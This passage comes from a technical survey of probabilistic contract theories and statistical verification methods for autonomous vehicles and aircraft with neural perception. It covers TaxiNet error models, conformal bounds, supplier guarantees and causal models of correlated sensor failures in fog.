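To use the rule, an engineer has to find a suitable $A$, which takes considerable work by hand. In *Compositional Verification of Probabilistic Systems using Learning* (2010), Feng, Kwiatkowska and Parker automate the search with L*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987. L* learns an unknown set of action sequences by asking a "teacher" whether particular sequences belong to the set and whether its current guess at the set is right. Here the teacher is a program that checks the two models.

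The method searches for $A$ alone, without its probability $p_A$. Lowering $p_A$ can't make the first premise of the rule false, and raising it can't make the second false. For each guess at $A$, the teacher can therefore find the lowest $p_A$ that is enough for $M_2$ and check whether $M_1$ achieves it.

For the controller and the device, with a required probability of 0.98, the search goes as follows:

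1. L* asks about short sequences. The teacher accepts a warning alone but rejects a shutdown without a warning, because the device would then fail with probability 0.1, more than the permitted 0.02.
2. L* guesses that $A$ is "shutdown never happens". The teacher finds that this would be enough if it held with probability at least 0.8. But the controller always sends the shutdown command eventually, so the probability is 0.
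3. The teacher examines the controller's most likely violation of the guess, which is a warning followed by a shutdown. This does no harm to the device, so the teacher tells L* to allow that sequence.
4. L* guesses "no shutdown before a warning". The device needs this with probability 0.8, the controller provides exactly 0.8, and the proof is complete.

If the required probability is 0.99, the device needs $A$ with probability at least 0.9. The teacher then examines a violation in which the system shuts down without a warning. This happens with probability 0.2 and makes the probability of failure 0.02, which is above the permitted 0.01. The method therefore correctly reports that the system violates the requirement.

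The search can fail even when the system meets its requirement, because there may be no assumption of this form that proves it. Feng and colleagues therefore also use each guess to compute lower and upper bounds on the probability that the system satisfies $G$. In the case studies where they could compute the exact probability, the lower bound matched it. *Assume-Guarantee Abstraction Refinement for Probabilistic Systems* (2012) proposes another way to build assumptions, which starts from a simplified version of a component and adds detail as the proof requires.

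The assumptions that L* finds can be very small. For a network of three sensors, it replaced a component of 10,662 states with an assumption of two states. *Automated Learning of Probabilistic Assumptions for Compositional Reasoning* (Feng, Kwiatkowska and Parker, 2011) also applies the method to software that decides which programs on NASA's Mars rovers may use the antennas or the drive motors. The largest version had five programs with over 17 million states in total. Checking the whole system at once exhausted the computer's memory, but a chain of learned assumptions gave a result in about 65 minutes. On smaller models, the method was often far slower than ordinary checking, taking 485 seconds instead of 0.08 on one client-server model.

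L* learns a short summary of one component that is sufficient for a proof. This is quite different from learning a causal model, because L* uses no driving logs and needs complete models of both components, including every probability. In the rover study, the researchers supplied the probability that a message gets lost. Causal learning would come earlier and help establish such probabilities from data. If the modeled controller skips the warning 20% of the time but the real one skips it 30% of the time, the proof is still correct for the model, but the real device fails with probability 0.03.

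### How other contract theories treat dependence

Delahaye and Caillaud do multiply probabilities. If two components satisfy their contracts with levels $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$, together they satisfy the composed contract with level $\beta_1\beta_2$. The theorem requires the two contracts to have separate random inputs, and the composition treats those inputs as independent. The composed contract holds whenever each component satisfies its contract on its own input history, and independence makes the probability of this $\beta_1\beta_2$.

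If rain is a random input in both the detector's contract and the brakes' contract, the theory does not define their composition. The engineer can stop treating rain as random, but each component then has to reach its level in the worst weather. A random input of one contract also can't be an output of the other component, so the brakes' contract can't treat the detector's report, which is an input to the brakes, as random. Delahaye and Caillaud get around this restriction by adding a component that can switch between a random value and the real output.

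In *Probabilistic contracts*, Delahaye, Caillaud and Legay (2011) extend this approach to cover both reliability, the probability that a system keeps its contract throughout a run, and availability, the share of time during which it does. They show how to check satisfaction and refinement with established verification methods, and prove theorems for reasoning about components separately. *Probabilistic contracts for component-based design* represents a contract as a small automaton with probabilities on its transitions, so the contract can limit a component's behaviour step by step.

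Pierluigi Nuzzo and colleagues put the probabilities inside the formulas. *Stochastic Assume-Guarantee Contracts for Cyber-Physical System Design Under Probabilistic Requirements* (2017), an early version of their theory, expresses assumptions and guarantees in a logic for quantities that vary randomly over time. A guarantee might be that, for the next three seconds, the car stays at least 2 metres from the pedestrian with probability 0.99. As with strict contracts, refinement relaxes assumptions and strengthens guarantees.

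Such guarantees must be combined carefully, because separate probability bounds give little information about how the events are related. If the car keeps its distance with probability 0.99 and stays in its lane with probability 0.99, it does both with probability at least 0.98. This is the best lower bound available without more information about how the two events depend on each other.

Hampus and Nyberg, in *Verifying Refinement of Probabilistic Contracts Using Timed Automata (With Proofs)* (2023), describe a component by its whole distribution of behaviours. For each possible input history, the component gives a probability distribution over output histories. A specification is a set of permitted components, and one specification refines another if it permits only components that the other also permits. If $\beta_1$ is a component without inputs and $\beta_2$ takes all its inputs from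 $\beta_1$, the probability that their outputs fall in the sets $\Theta_1$ and $\Theta_2$ is

$$\int_{\Theta_1} \beta_2(\theta_1)(\Theta_2)\, \beta_1(d\theta_1).$$

The formula weights the second component's response to each output history $\theta_1$ of the first by the probability of that history. The brakes can therefore respond differently to early and late detections, and the formula does not assume that the components are independent. But any dependence between them must pass through $\theta_1$, so if rain affects both, the first component's output must include information about the rain. The composition also runs only from the first component to the second, so it does not directly cover a loop in which braking changes the next camera image.

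Hampus and Nyberg's contracts put a lower bound on the probability of a guarantee, given an assumption, and use automata with clocks to define which histories are accepted. In one example, an automaton accepts histories in which a motor does not exceed 200 °C in the first 1,000 seconds and does not overheat twice within 1,000 seconds. Their algorithm can check refinement between such specifications in a finite number of steps, which an earlier version could not ensure.

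Two more recent theories are closer to learned driving components. *Towards Probabilistic Contracts for Intelligent Cyber-Physical Systems* (Blohm, Fränzle and colleagues, 2025) addresses contracts for systems that combine learned software with physical machinery. In *A Theory of Probabilistic Contracts* (2024, with a later journal version), Hampus and Nyberg list machine learning and "ghost objects", which a sensor reports but which are not there, among the sources of randomness that a contract theory should handle. Their theory starts from a general framework for contracts on systems with inputs and outputs and applies it to probabilistic behaviour. It includes rules for proving that component contracts together imply a system contract, which they illustrate with automatic emergency braking.

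In this theory, an engineer can specify independence and prove it. Before multiplying two probabilities, the engineer would derive their independence from statements about the separate components, for instance that brake faults do not depend on what the detector reports. The rules of the contract theory can't establish whether such a statement is true of a real car, because that is a question about causes.

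## Statistical models of learned perception in system verification

A probabilistic contract for a pedestrian detector needs a miss rate, which the proof rules don't supply. Researchers therefore run the network on labelled images and put the measured error frequencies into the system model, in place of both the camera and the network. The result is a perception abstraction, a set of output probabilities for each state of the world. Most perception abstractions contain no causal model, so an engineer can learn from them how often the network is wrong in each state, but not why.

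### From counted errors to a Markov chain

Much of this research uses an aircraft on the ground rather than a car. TaxiNet, a neural network in an experimental Boeing system, takes a picture of the taxiway and estimates how far the aircraft is from the centreline and at what angle it is pointing. A controller then steers it back towards the line. The aircraft fails if it strays more than 8 metres from the line or turns more than 35 degrees away from it. Păsăreanu, in *Compositional Verification and Runtime Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, explains how to calculate the probability of such a failure, with a method that she and her colleagues published in 2023. It has five steps:

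1. The analyst divides position and heading into a few ranges. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, use five ranges of position and three of heading, which gives 15 states, plus one for failure.
2. The network estimates the state in each of 11,108 labelled images. The analyst counts the results in a confusion matrix, whose entry $C(s, y)$ is the number of images in which the aircraft was in state $s$ and the network's estimate was $y$.
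3. Dividing each entry by the total of its row gives the probability of each estimate in each state: $\alpha(y \mid s) = C(s, y) / \sum_{y'} C(s, y')$.
4. The analyst adds a controller $g$, which turns an estimate into a steering command, and the dynamics $f$, which give the next state for each state and command. The probability of moving from $s$ to $s'$ is the total probability of all estimates that lead there:

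$$P(s, s') = \sum_{y:\ f(s,\, g(y)) = s'} \alpha(y \mid s).$$

5. PRISM calculates the probability of reaching the failure state.

The resulting model is a discrete-time Markov chain, in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current one. Suppose a chain has three states: on the line, off the line, and off the taxiway. The network is right 90% of the time when the aircraft is on the line and 80% of the time when it is off the line. The controller steers only if the network reports that the aircraft is off the line. If the aircraft is on the line, steering takes it off. If the aircraft is off the line, steering brings it back, but it leaves the taxiway if the controller does nothing.

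In each step, an aircraft on the line drifts off it with probability 0.1, and an aircraft off the line leaves the taxiway with probability 0.2. An aircraft that starts on the line has a 2% probability of leaving the taxiway within two steps and a 30% probability within twenty.

The chain needs one row of probabilities per state, however many neurons or pixels there are, so the method works for networks far too large to verify directly. But the model treats everything outside the chosen states, such as light, contrast and skid marks, as random. The measured frequencies are also only estimates, so Păsăreanu and her colleagues used a second program, FACT, to turn the counts into a confidence interval for the probability of failure.

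They also added a guard that rejects images on which the network is likely to be wrong. A program called Prophecy learned the guard's rules from the network's activations, and 9,125 of the 11,108 images (82.1%) passed. The analyst then recomputes the confusion matrix using only the images that passed. After a set number of rejections, the system aborts and can hand control to the pilot. Păsăreanu reports that the guard improved safety, but how often the system aborts depends heavily on the number of rejections allowed. If rejections were independent and one were enough to trigger a handover, the aircraft would hand over within 20 images 98% of the time.

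#### Errors that the controller can tolerate

A second analysis uses no probabilities. It lets the network output any estimate and computes the weakest assumption, the most permissive restriction on the outputs that still keeps the aircraft safe. Position and heading each have three ranges, so there are nine possible estimates. When the aircraft is far to one side and sharply turned, three of the nine are acceptable. The network may place the aircraft too close to the centre or estimate its heading as too straight, but it may not make both errors at once.

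This is useful for training and testing because developers learn which errors matter. Nobody can prove that TaxiNet always meets the assumption, so Păsăreanu proposes a monitor that checks the sequence of estimates and puts the aircraft into a safe state if the estimates violate the assumption. With such a monitor, safety no longer depends on whether the test images were typical, although how often the aircraft has to stop still depends on this. The team used PRISM to calculate how often it would stop with a more accurate and a less accurate network.

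### Bright and dark taxiways

TaxiNet estimates the heading correctly in 91.25% of bright images but only 53.87% of dark ones. Watson and colleagues therefore build a separate confusion matrix for each kind of lighting. They calculate the probability of failure over two consecutive scenarios, each consisting of 20 steps in one kind of lighting. They assume that the aircraft starts on the line and pointing straight with probability at least 0.9, and report the worst case under this assumption.

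| First 20 steps | Next 20 steps | Probability of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Bright | Bright | 3.0% |
| Bright | Dark | 32.3% |
| Dark | Bright | 36.8% |
| Dark | Dark | 55.1% |
| Mixed | Mixed | 30.7% |

In the "mixed" row, the lighting is drawn afresh at every step in the proportions of the whole dataset, so it can switch between bright and dark from one image to the next. The result is ten times too high for an aircraft that taxis in bright light and only slightly more than half the correct value for one that taxis in the dark.

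Lighting can also distort the comparison between states. Watson and colleagues give counts for four of the 15 states. The percentages below, calculated from two of their rows, include only images for which the network's estimate was also one of those four states.

| Actual state | Share of images that are dark | Correct when bright | Correct when dark | Correct in all images | Correct if half were dark |
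|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the line, straight | 52% | 91% | 44% | 66% | 67% |
| Left of the line, straight | 66% | 85% | 11% | 36% | 48% |

The network is worse to the left of the line in both kinds of lighting, but a confusion matrix built from all the images exaggerates the difference because more of the images from that side are dark. Lighting plays the same role here as weather did in the luminance example. Using a separate matrix for each kind of lighting corrects for lighting, but not for wet tarmac or any other condition that is unevenly distributed in the dataset.

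To combine scenarios, Watson and colleagues summarise each one by a vector $b$, which gives the probability of failure from each starting state, and a matrix $A$, which gives the probabilities of ending in each of the other states. Two scenarios in sequence fail with probabilities

$$b_1 + A_1 b_2,$$

because the aircraft either fails in the first or survives it and fails in the second. The program computes each summary once and can then reuse it in any order.

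They also prove a bound for scenarios whose order is not known in advance. Suppose that some condition on the starting position holds again after every scenario the aircraft survives, and that under this condition each scenario fails with probability at most $\varepsilon$. Then a sequence of $k$ scenarios fails with probability at most $1 - (1 - \varepsilon)^k$. For bright scenarios alone, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ suffices, so the bound for ten scenarios is 9.6%. For any sequence of bright and dark scenarios, they needed $\varepsilon = 0.306$, and the bound for ten is 97%, valid but too high to be useful. Watson and colleagues warn that their models are high-level abstractions and that readers should not take the error probabilities too literally.

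Their other case is a simulated model racing car that estimates its position with lidar. The scenarios are left turns, right turns and straight segments. The car fails with probability up to 33.8% over four left turns but only 6.9% over four right turns, so its designers would know to work on left turns. The controller in this model always has the correct segment type, which a real car would have to infer.

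### Ranges instead of exact probabilities

A Markov chain takes measured frequencies as exact probabilities, so if a frequency is measured at 90% but the true figure is 88%, an unsafe system may look safe. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues, 2025) replaces each frequency with a range, and the model checker then assumes the worst values in all the ranges. The paper studies automatic emergency braking, in which a car approaches a stationary obstacle and brakes only when its detector finds the obstacle.

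They first divide the distance to the obstacle into bins and compute a confidence interval for the detection rate in each. All the intervals have to be right together, so the permitted error probability is split equally among the bins. With 40 bins and an overall confidence of 95%, each interval may be wrong with probability $0.05/40$, or 0.125%.

These intervals cover only the average rate in a bin. A detector that finds the obstacle 90% of the time on average may find it 95% of the time at the near end of the bin and 85% at the far end. The method therefore fits a smooth curve of detection rate against distance, measures how much the curve changes within the bin, and widens the interval by that amount on both sides. In this example the change is 10 percentage points, so an interval from 89% to 91% would widen to 79% to 100%. Narrow bins need less widening, but each contains fewer images,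 so its confidence interval is wider before this adjustment.

Cleaveland and colleagues prove that the resulting interval contains the true probability of safety with the chosen confidence, provided that the curve does not understate the change within any bin. They checked this in CARLA with the object detector YOLO11, collecting 181,000 images from 500 drives towards a parked car at 6 metres per second. In another 500 drives, the braking system controlled the car, which started 50 metres away at 20 metres per second. The car crashed in 330 of these drives, which puts the true crash probability between 62% and 70% with 95% confidence.

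The range from the full method contained this whole interval for every bin width tested. The range from a model with exact frequencies never did, and without the widening step the method worked only for narrow bins. Few studies of this kind compare their bounds with what actually happened, so this is strong evidence that exact frequencies can mislead. But all the drives used one obstacle in one simulator, and in a companion test with an artificial detector, wide bins gave very loose bounds.

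### Errors that last for several frames

In all the models so far, the network makes a fresh random error at each step, with a probability that depends only on the current state. In a real video, much of what caused an error in one frame is still there in the next.

In the earlier clothing example, half of all pedestrians wore dark clothing. The miss rate was 20% for them and 2% for the rest, for an average of 11%. Suppose that the car avoids a collision if it detects the pedestrian in at least one of several frames, and that misses are independent given the clothing.

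| Frames | Probability of missing all, from the average rate | Actual probability |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.13% | 0.40% |
| 10 | 0.000000026% | 0.0000051% |

A model that uses only the average rate is too optimistic by a factor of three for three frames and nearly 200 for ten. It can also be too pessimistic. If the car needed a detection in all three frames, the model would predict a success rate of 70.5%, while the actual rate is 72.7%.

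A Markov chain can represent a perception bias that depends on the state. For example, in the dark, TaxiNet often gives the same wrong estimate when the aircraft is left of the line and pointing straight, and the confusion matrix includes this error. The chain is inaccurate when a factor outside the state persists, such as clothing or a dirty lens.

Ranges can help if they are wide enough. In the clothing example, the conditional miss rate always lies between 2% and 20%, whatever happened in earlier frames. A model checker that may pick any value in that range at each step gets at most $0.2^3$, or 0.8%, for three misses in a row, which is a valid bound. But a confidence interval around the average miss rate need not contain the conditional rate. With plenty of data, the interval might run from 10% to 12%, and the bound would be 0.17%, less than half of the true 0.40%.

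Dependence also affects how much information the data provide. The 181,000 images that Cleaveland and colleagues collected came from only 500 drives. A bin 5 metres wide contains about 4,300 images, or eight or nine per drive. If images from the same drive and bin nearly always gave the same result, those 4,300 images would be equivalent to about 500 independent observations, and the confidence interval should be almost three times as wide.

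One remedy is to add the lasting condition to the state, as Watson and colleagues do by keeping the lighting the same for 20 steps. If the model distinguished pedestrians by their clothing, the misses in the example would be independent again. A causal model could help choose these conditions, because it lists the common causes of errors in different frames. But the remedy works only if someone has recorded the condition.

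#### Bounds for whole runs

Analysts can also avoid the problem by treating each whole run, rather than each frame, as one observation. Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025) do this in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, using conformal prediction, which turns past errors into a limit on future ones. Suppose we record the largest perception error in each of 99 runs. If a new run comes from the same source, its largest error is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 100, so with 95% probability it is no larger than the 95th smallest of the recorded errors. This holds however the errors within a run depend on each other.

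A single limit on perception error for the whole run is often too loose, since perception may be poor in one corner and good everywhere else. Geng and colleagues therefore divide the vehicle's positions into regions and compute a limit for each. They split the permitted 5% among the regions and choose the boundaries with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and recombines the best candidates. The verification program Verisig then computes every position the vehicle could reach if its perception errors stayed within the limits. If none of these positions is unsafe, the vehicle is safe with at least 95% probability.

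They compared this with an existing method whose limits vary with time instead of position. In Mountain Car, a standard problem in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill, a network estimates the car's position from images. Using seven regions reduced the total width of the reachable sets from 5.508 to 4.360, but the calculation took 256 hours instead of 48. For a one-tenth-scale racing car with lidar, the total area was nearly the same with both methods (2.456 and 2.469 square metres). With the new method, they proved that the car stays at least 21.1 centimetres from the walls, compared with 20.0 with the existing one.

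The statistical guarantee's main condition is that future runs come from the same source as the recorded ones, with the same controller. A new planner would take the car to different places and so produce different errors. Geng and colleagues blurred the Mountain Car images to test their method under changed conditions, but they set the limits using runs with the same blur. The experiment therefore exposed the network to unfamiliar images without testing whether the guarantee holds when future runs differ from the recorded ones.

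The method also needs many runs for a stricter guarantee. With a single region, the largest of $N$ recorded errors is a valid limit only if the permitted failure probability is at least $1/(N+1)$. A 99.99% guarantee therefore needs at least 9,999 runs, and about seven times as many if seven regions share the permitted failure probability equally.

### Emergency braking with guarantees from suppliers

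A carmaker usually knows more about its system than test runs can show. For example, it may have the controller's source code and written specifications for the sensors. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that combines such knowledge with simulation to produce one probability for the whole system.

Their main example is a car that must keep its distance from the car ahead. It has three contracts:

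- The perception system reports the distance to within a stated error.
- The controller brakes fully whenever the reported distance is below a danger threshold.
- Full braking slows the car by a stated amount.

The perception system takes the median of three distance readings, from a radar, a laser sensor and a camera with a learned distance estimator. The radar's manufacturer guarantees its accuracy if the car ahead is wide enough, and the laser's manufacturer guarantees its accuracy if there is no rain or snow. The camera has no guarantee, but the median is accurate whenever any two readings are, because it equals one of them or lies between them. For example, if the true distance is 30 metres and the radar reads 29.5, the laser 30.4 and the camera 80, the median is 30.4.

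The perception contract therefore follows without any tests whenever both sensors are within their guaranteed conditions. This covers 35% of the simulated scenes, and the tool spends all its simulation time on the other 65%. If $p$ is the proven lower limit on the success rate in that 65%, the limit for all scenes is $0.35 + 0.65p$. Vin and colleagues proved the controller's contract in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. For the brakes, they assumed a success rate of 99%, reasoning that a manufacturer could establish it by separate testing.

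After eight hours of simulation, the tool showed that the car keeps its distance with probability at least 94.59%. Testing the whole system for the same time gave a lower bound of 91.55%, both with 99.8% confidence. Vin and colleagues add that the combined method proved a higher lower bound in 15 minutes than whole-system testing did in eight hours. Skipping 35% of the scenes lets the same testing budget cover only about 1.5 times as many, so the saved tests alone can't explain such a large gap. Some of it probably comes from scenes that the guarantees count as safe but that did not all pass in simulation.

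The second example, a drone that flies along a wall in wind, is easier to interpret. Proofs and assumed guarantees covered 53% of the scenes, which should make the tests about 2.1 times as effective. As expected, the permitted failure rate fell by about half, from 0.39% to 0.19%, at 99.9% confidence.

The tool simulates complete runs and counts how many satisfy the contract, so it doesn't have to treat frames as independent. But the sensors in the example were very simple. The simulated camera reported the true distance plus a small random error, and no neural network processed images. Vin and colleagues leave the difference between simulation and reality for later work. The example therefore shows how to combine evidence, but it doesn't establish how safe a learned detector is.

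Stricter guarantees take far more testing, just as showing a lower death rate takes more miles driven without a death. Showing with 99.9% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 69,000 simulated runs without a failure.

### When the test data don't match the road

Like the miss rate in a driving log, the results of all these methods depend on the mix of conditions in the data. TaxiNet's accuracy for heading is 84% if 20% of taxiing takes place in the dark, and 73% if 50% does.

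Păsăreanu gives several replies to this objection. She describes the method as an analysis of the average case, and argues that a system should be safe at least on average. For rare events, analysts can sample unusual conditions separately. A guard can also reject images unlike the training data, provided it can recognise them reliably.

Her most useful reply is to treat the probabilities as unknowns. In the invented three-state chain, let $r$ be the probability that the network misjudges an aircraft on the line and $q$ the probability that it misjudges one off the line. The probability of failure within two steps is $rq$. If this must not exceed 0.5% and $r$ is 10%, then $q$ may be at most 5%. This calculation uses no images. It gives the accuracy that the network must reach, but someone still has to find out whether the network reaches it in the aircraft's operating conditions.

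Scenarios handle a changed mixture more directly, because the analyst can reweight bright and dark taxiing. But Watson and colleagues rely on an expert to choose the scenarios and supply a dataset for each. Geng and colleagues' algorithm finds its regions automatically, but it divides only the vehicle's positions, not the weather or the light. Neither approach will reveal that TaxiNet fails on wet tarmac if nobody recorded whether the tarmac was wet.

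A learned causal model would also miss variables that were not recorded, but it could help an expert choose among those that were. It would also make explicit the scenario method's assumption that the network's error rates within a scenario stay the same when the scenario becomes more or less common. Watson and colleagues assume that the lighting and the aircraft's state together determine the distribution of the network's estimates. If most dark images in the dataset also show wet tarmac, the accuracy of 53.87% may not hold on a dry night.

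## Deriving contracts from a learned causal model

An engineer can use a causal model of a learned component to write both the assumption and the guarantee of a contract. The assumption should mention the conditions that the graph shows as the component's causes, and the guarantee can draw on the failure rate that the learned mechanism gives for each combination of those conditions. Researchers have demonstrated some of these steps separately, but have only argued for the others.

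### From graph to contract

The procedure would go as follows:

1. Find the component's output in the graph and list its direct causes outside the component, such as fog and distance. These are the variables of the assumption.
2. Take the probability of failure for each combination of their values from the learned mechanism. If the data fix only a range, use the worse end. These probabilities are the guarantee.
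3. Combine the contract with those of the other components, and keep every condition that affects more than one of them as a variable. Then average over how often each combination of conditions occurs.
4. On the road, check that the conditions meet the assumption, that they are as common as assumed, and that the component fails no more often than guaranteed.

The assumption should contain causes because other predictors can become unreliable. In a driving log, other cars' rear fog lamps may predict missed detections about as well as fog does. But drivers in another country may switch them on only in very dense fog. The miss rate in scenes with lit lamps would then exceed the guarantee, even though the detector has not changed.

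A direct cause is sometimes impractical to use in a contract. If fog affects misses only through image contrast, contrast is the direct cause, but it is not something a route can be planned around. The contract can mention fog instead, but its guarantee then also depends on whatever makes fog lower the contrast, including the camera and the headlights. The car partly controls other causes, such as distance and speed, so the planner's contract has to keep them within limits. This calls for the kind of circular rule that Kwiatkowska and colleagues provide.

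Each guarantee also holds only under certain conditions. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) argues that data-driven results can inform a contract if their assumptions about input distribution, model fidelity and statistics are explicit, and that engineers must keep these assumptions when they combine contracts. A contract that gives a miss rate of 15% in fog should therefore also give the software version, the camera and the source of the images.

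### Two sensors in fog

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a car has two sensors that each miss 1% of objects overall. It is foggy 5% of the time, and each sensor misses 15% of objects in fog. In clear weather each must therefore miss $(0.01 - 0.05 \times 0.15)/0.95$, or 0.26%. The sensors err independently given the weather.

An engineer who assumes that the misses are independent multiplies 1% by 1% and gets a joint miss rate of 0.0001. With fog as a common cause, the calculation is

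$$\sum_w P(w)\,a(w)\,b(w) = 0.95 \times 0.0026^2 + 0.05 \times 0.15^2 \approx 0.00113,$$

where $w$ is the weather and $a(w)$ and $b(w)$ are the two sensors' miss rates in it. The result is eleven times as high, and more than 99% of the joint misses happen in fog.

With a log that covers both sensors, the engineer could have found 0.00113 by counting. The causal model becomes useful when the conditions change. If the car moves to a region where it is foggy 20% of the time, the engineer changes $P(w)$ and keeps the same miss rates.

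| Share of fog | Miss rate in fog | Each sensor's overall miss rate | Product of the overall rates | Joint miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15% | 1.0% | 0.0001 | 0.00113 |
| 20% | 15% | 3.2% | 0.0010 | 0.0045 |
| 20% | 12% | 2.6% | 0.0007 | 0.0029 |
| 20% | 18% | 3.8% | 0.0015 | 0.0065 |

The last two rows apply if the engineer knows only that the miss rate in fog lies between 12% and 18%. The joint rate then lies between about 0.0029 and 0.0065. This range is proportionally wider than the one for single sensors because the joint rate depends on the square of the miss rate.

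The same formula gives the maximum share of fog the contract can allow. If the joint miss rate must not exceed 0.002, fog may make up at most 8.9% of driving when each sensor misses 15% in fog, and at most 6.2% when each misses 18%. A cautious contract would assume no more than 6% fog.

### When the recalculation is valid

Elias Bareinboim and Judea Pearl call this problem transportability. It is the problem of deciding when a result from one setting, perhaps combined with some data from a second, gives the right answer in the second. They add a node to the causal graph for each difference between the settings and draw an arrow from it to the variable whose mechanism differs. In the fog example, the only such arrow points to fog. Fog is more common in the new region, but each sensor responds to it as before, so the recalculation is valid. *Causal Inference* (2025), a comparison of three frameworks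 for studying cause and effect, describes this invariance of mechanisms as an emphasis of structural models.

An arrow into a sensor would mean that the old figures for that sensor do not apply in the new region. Suppose the fog there is denser and each sensor misses 25% of objects in it. The joint miss rate is then 0.0125, nearly three times the predicted 0.0045. One could say that the mechanism has changed, or that "fog" was too coarse a variable and figures based on visibility in metres would have carried over to the new region.

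The recalculation can also fail even when the fog is the same. Suppose most fog in the original log occurred in winter, when pedestrians wear dark coats, and the coats caused some of the misses. In a coastal town with summer fog, the miss rate in fog would be lower than 15%. The engineer can fix this by adding clothing to the model, but only if someone recorded what the pedestrians wore.

If only one mechanism changes, the engineer has to remeasure only that one. Suppose a new camera replaces one of the sensors and misses 10% of objects in fog instead of 15%. The joint rate with 20% fog is then about 0.0030. Retraining a detector also changes a mechanism, so the old rates may not apply to the new network, even if its average accuracy is the same.

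#### Checking a model in a new place

Engineers can test whether the old perception error rates still hold in a new environment. In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) first build a model with a range for each error rate and compute the worst-case probability that the system violates its safety requirement. They then collect data in the new environment and calculate how probable it is, given those data, that the new error rates lie within the old ranges. The final guarantee gives a minimum probability that the system is safe, together with the confidence that the model behind it still fits.

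In the fog example, this check needs a fair amount of data. Suppose the engineer considers every miss rate equally likely beforehand and then observes 100 objects in the new region's fog. If a sensor misses 15 of them, there is only about a 60% probability that its true miss rate lies between 12% and 18%. If it misses 20, the probability is about 26%.

Some states of a system model have little data, so Peper and colleagues summarise the fit by its median over all states. In their experiments, this median separated familiar from changed environments well. Relying on the median is risky for a safety argument, because it can be high while almost half the states fit badly, and those may well include rare states such as dense fog.

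### Too little data, unidentifiable quantities and wrong graphs

A range such as 12% to 18% can have different origins, and they call for different remedies.

An estimated miss rate may come from a small sample. If a sensor misses 15% of about 540 independent objects in fog, the 95% confidence interval for its miss rate runs from roughly 12% to 18%. With a hundred times as many objects, the interval narrows to between 14.7% and 15.3%, and the range for the joint miss rate narrows to between 0.0043 and 0.0047. If the engineer uses a separate 95% interval for each sensor, the probability that both intervals contain the true miss rates is at least 90%.

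The same range can also come from a quantity that the data do not identify. Suppose annotators establish that the sensor detected 82% of objects in fog and missed 12%, but can't tell whether it detected the other 6% or something next to them. The miss rate lies between 12% and 18%, however many images they label. An engineer who drops the unclear cases gets 12.8%, and more labels only narrow the confidence interval around a number that may be wrong. More data also doesn't close the gap between the bounds on a confounded effect. The engineer has to carry both ends of the range through the calculation and add a margin for sampling error at each end.

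A wrong graph is harder to notice. Suppose distance also affects both sensors, but the model leaves it out. Half of the objects in fog are far away, where each sensor misses 28%, and half are near, where each misses 2%. The average is still 15%, so every rate in the model is correct. But the sensors tend to miss the same objects, so both miss 3.94% of objects in fog rather than 2.25%. With fog 20% of the time, the joint miss rate is 0.0079, which is above the range of 0.0029 to 0.0065. More data on each sensor separately would make the engineer more certain of the model's incorrect estimate of 0.0045.

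Confidence intervals cover only the first of these errors, the one caused by a small sample. They describe how much an estimate would vary between samples if the model were right. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) similarly argues that better calibration of a model's probabilities cannot recover a hazard outside the hypotheses the model represents.

Engineers can still check whether a graph is wrong by testing its predictions. The two sensors should both miss about 12 of 540 objects in fog if fog is the only common cause, and about 21 if distance also matters as described. Engineers can also calculate the joint miss rate under every graph they consider plausible and put the highest result into the contract. This protects them if one of those graphs is correct, but not if there is a common cause that nobody thought of.

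### A fault tree and a causal network for two sensors

Safety engineers often analyse redundant sensors with a fault tree, a diagram that traces a failure back through "and" and "or" gates to basic events. They usually assume that these events are independent. Gansch and colleagues compare a fault tree with a causal Bayesian network for an invented perception system with two sensors. Object size and occlusion (how much of the object is hidden) affect the first sensor, while distance and traffic density affect the second. The network adds arrows from object size and traffic density to occlusion, so dense traffic affects both sensors.

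According to their tables, the sensors miss 1.50% and 1.22% of objects. Multiplying these rates gives 0.000183, and the full calculation gives 0.000193, only 6% more. Ignoring the common cause hardly matters here because dense traffic raises the second sensor's miss rate from 0.30% to 2.48% but the first sensor's only from 1.37% to 1.63%. In the fog example, ignoring it made the result eleven times too low. A common cause makes redundancy much less effective only when it strongly affects both sensors, and engineers can check this before they build a more elaborate model.

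The two methods differ more on what to improve. Gansch and colleagues measure the factor by which the system's failure rate would fall without a given condition. For dense traffic, this factor is 3.59 in the network but infinite in the fault tree, where the system never fails without dense traffic. Part of this difference comes from the gates, which are strict in the tree and slightly imperfect in the network, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dependence.

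A comparison within the network is cleaner. The failure rate is lower by a factor of 2.49 in scenes that happen to have no occlusion, but removing occlusion while leaving traffic unchanged would lower it by a factor of only 1.97. The observed factor is larger because scenes without occlusion also have less traffic and larger objects, so a contract based on it would overstate the benefit of removing occlusion.

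### A causal model of camera errors in closed-loop simulation

Composition also requires knowing how the vehicle reacts to perception errors. To study this, engineers at Volvo Cars, the Dutch research organisation TNO and the Swedish driving-software company Zenseact use a causal Bayesian network to decide when a simulated camera should make a mistake (Fei, Johansson and colleagues, 2026, *A Causal Probabilistic Framework for Perception-Informed Closed-Loop Simulation of Autonomous Driving*). These mistakes change the list of objects that the driving software receives, so the simulator does not have to render images and a run takes much less computation.

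The network contains three causal chains. In the first, darkness, fog, spray and scratches on the lens reduce contrast or add noise, and the camera may lose the object. A contrast-to-noise ratio below 3 counts as too low for detection, and one above 6 as normally sufficient. In the second, rain and hot air blur the object's edges and distort its apparent size and distance. In the third, two vehicles overlap in the image, and the detector may merge them into one.

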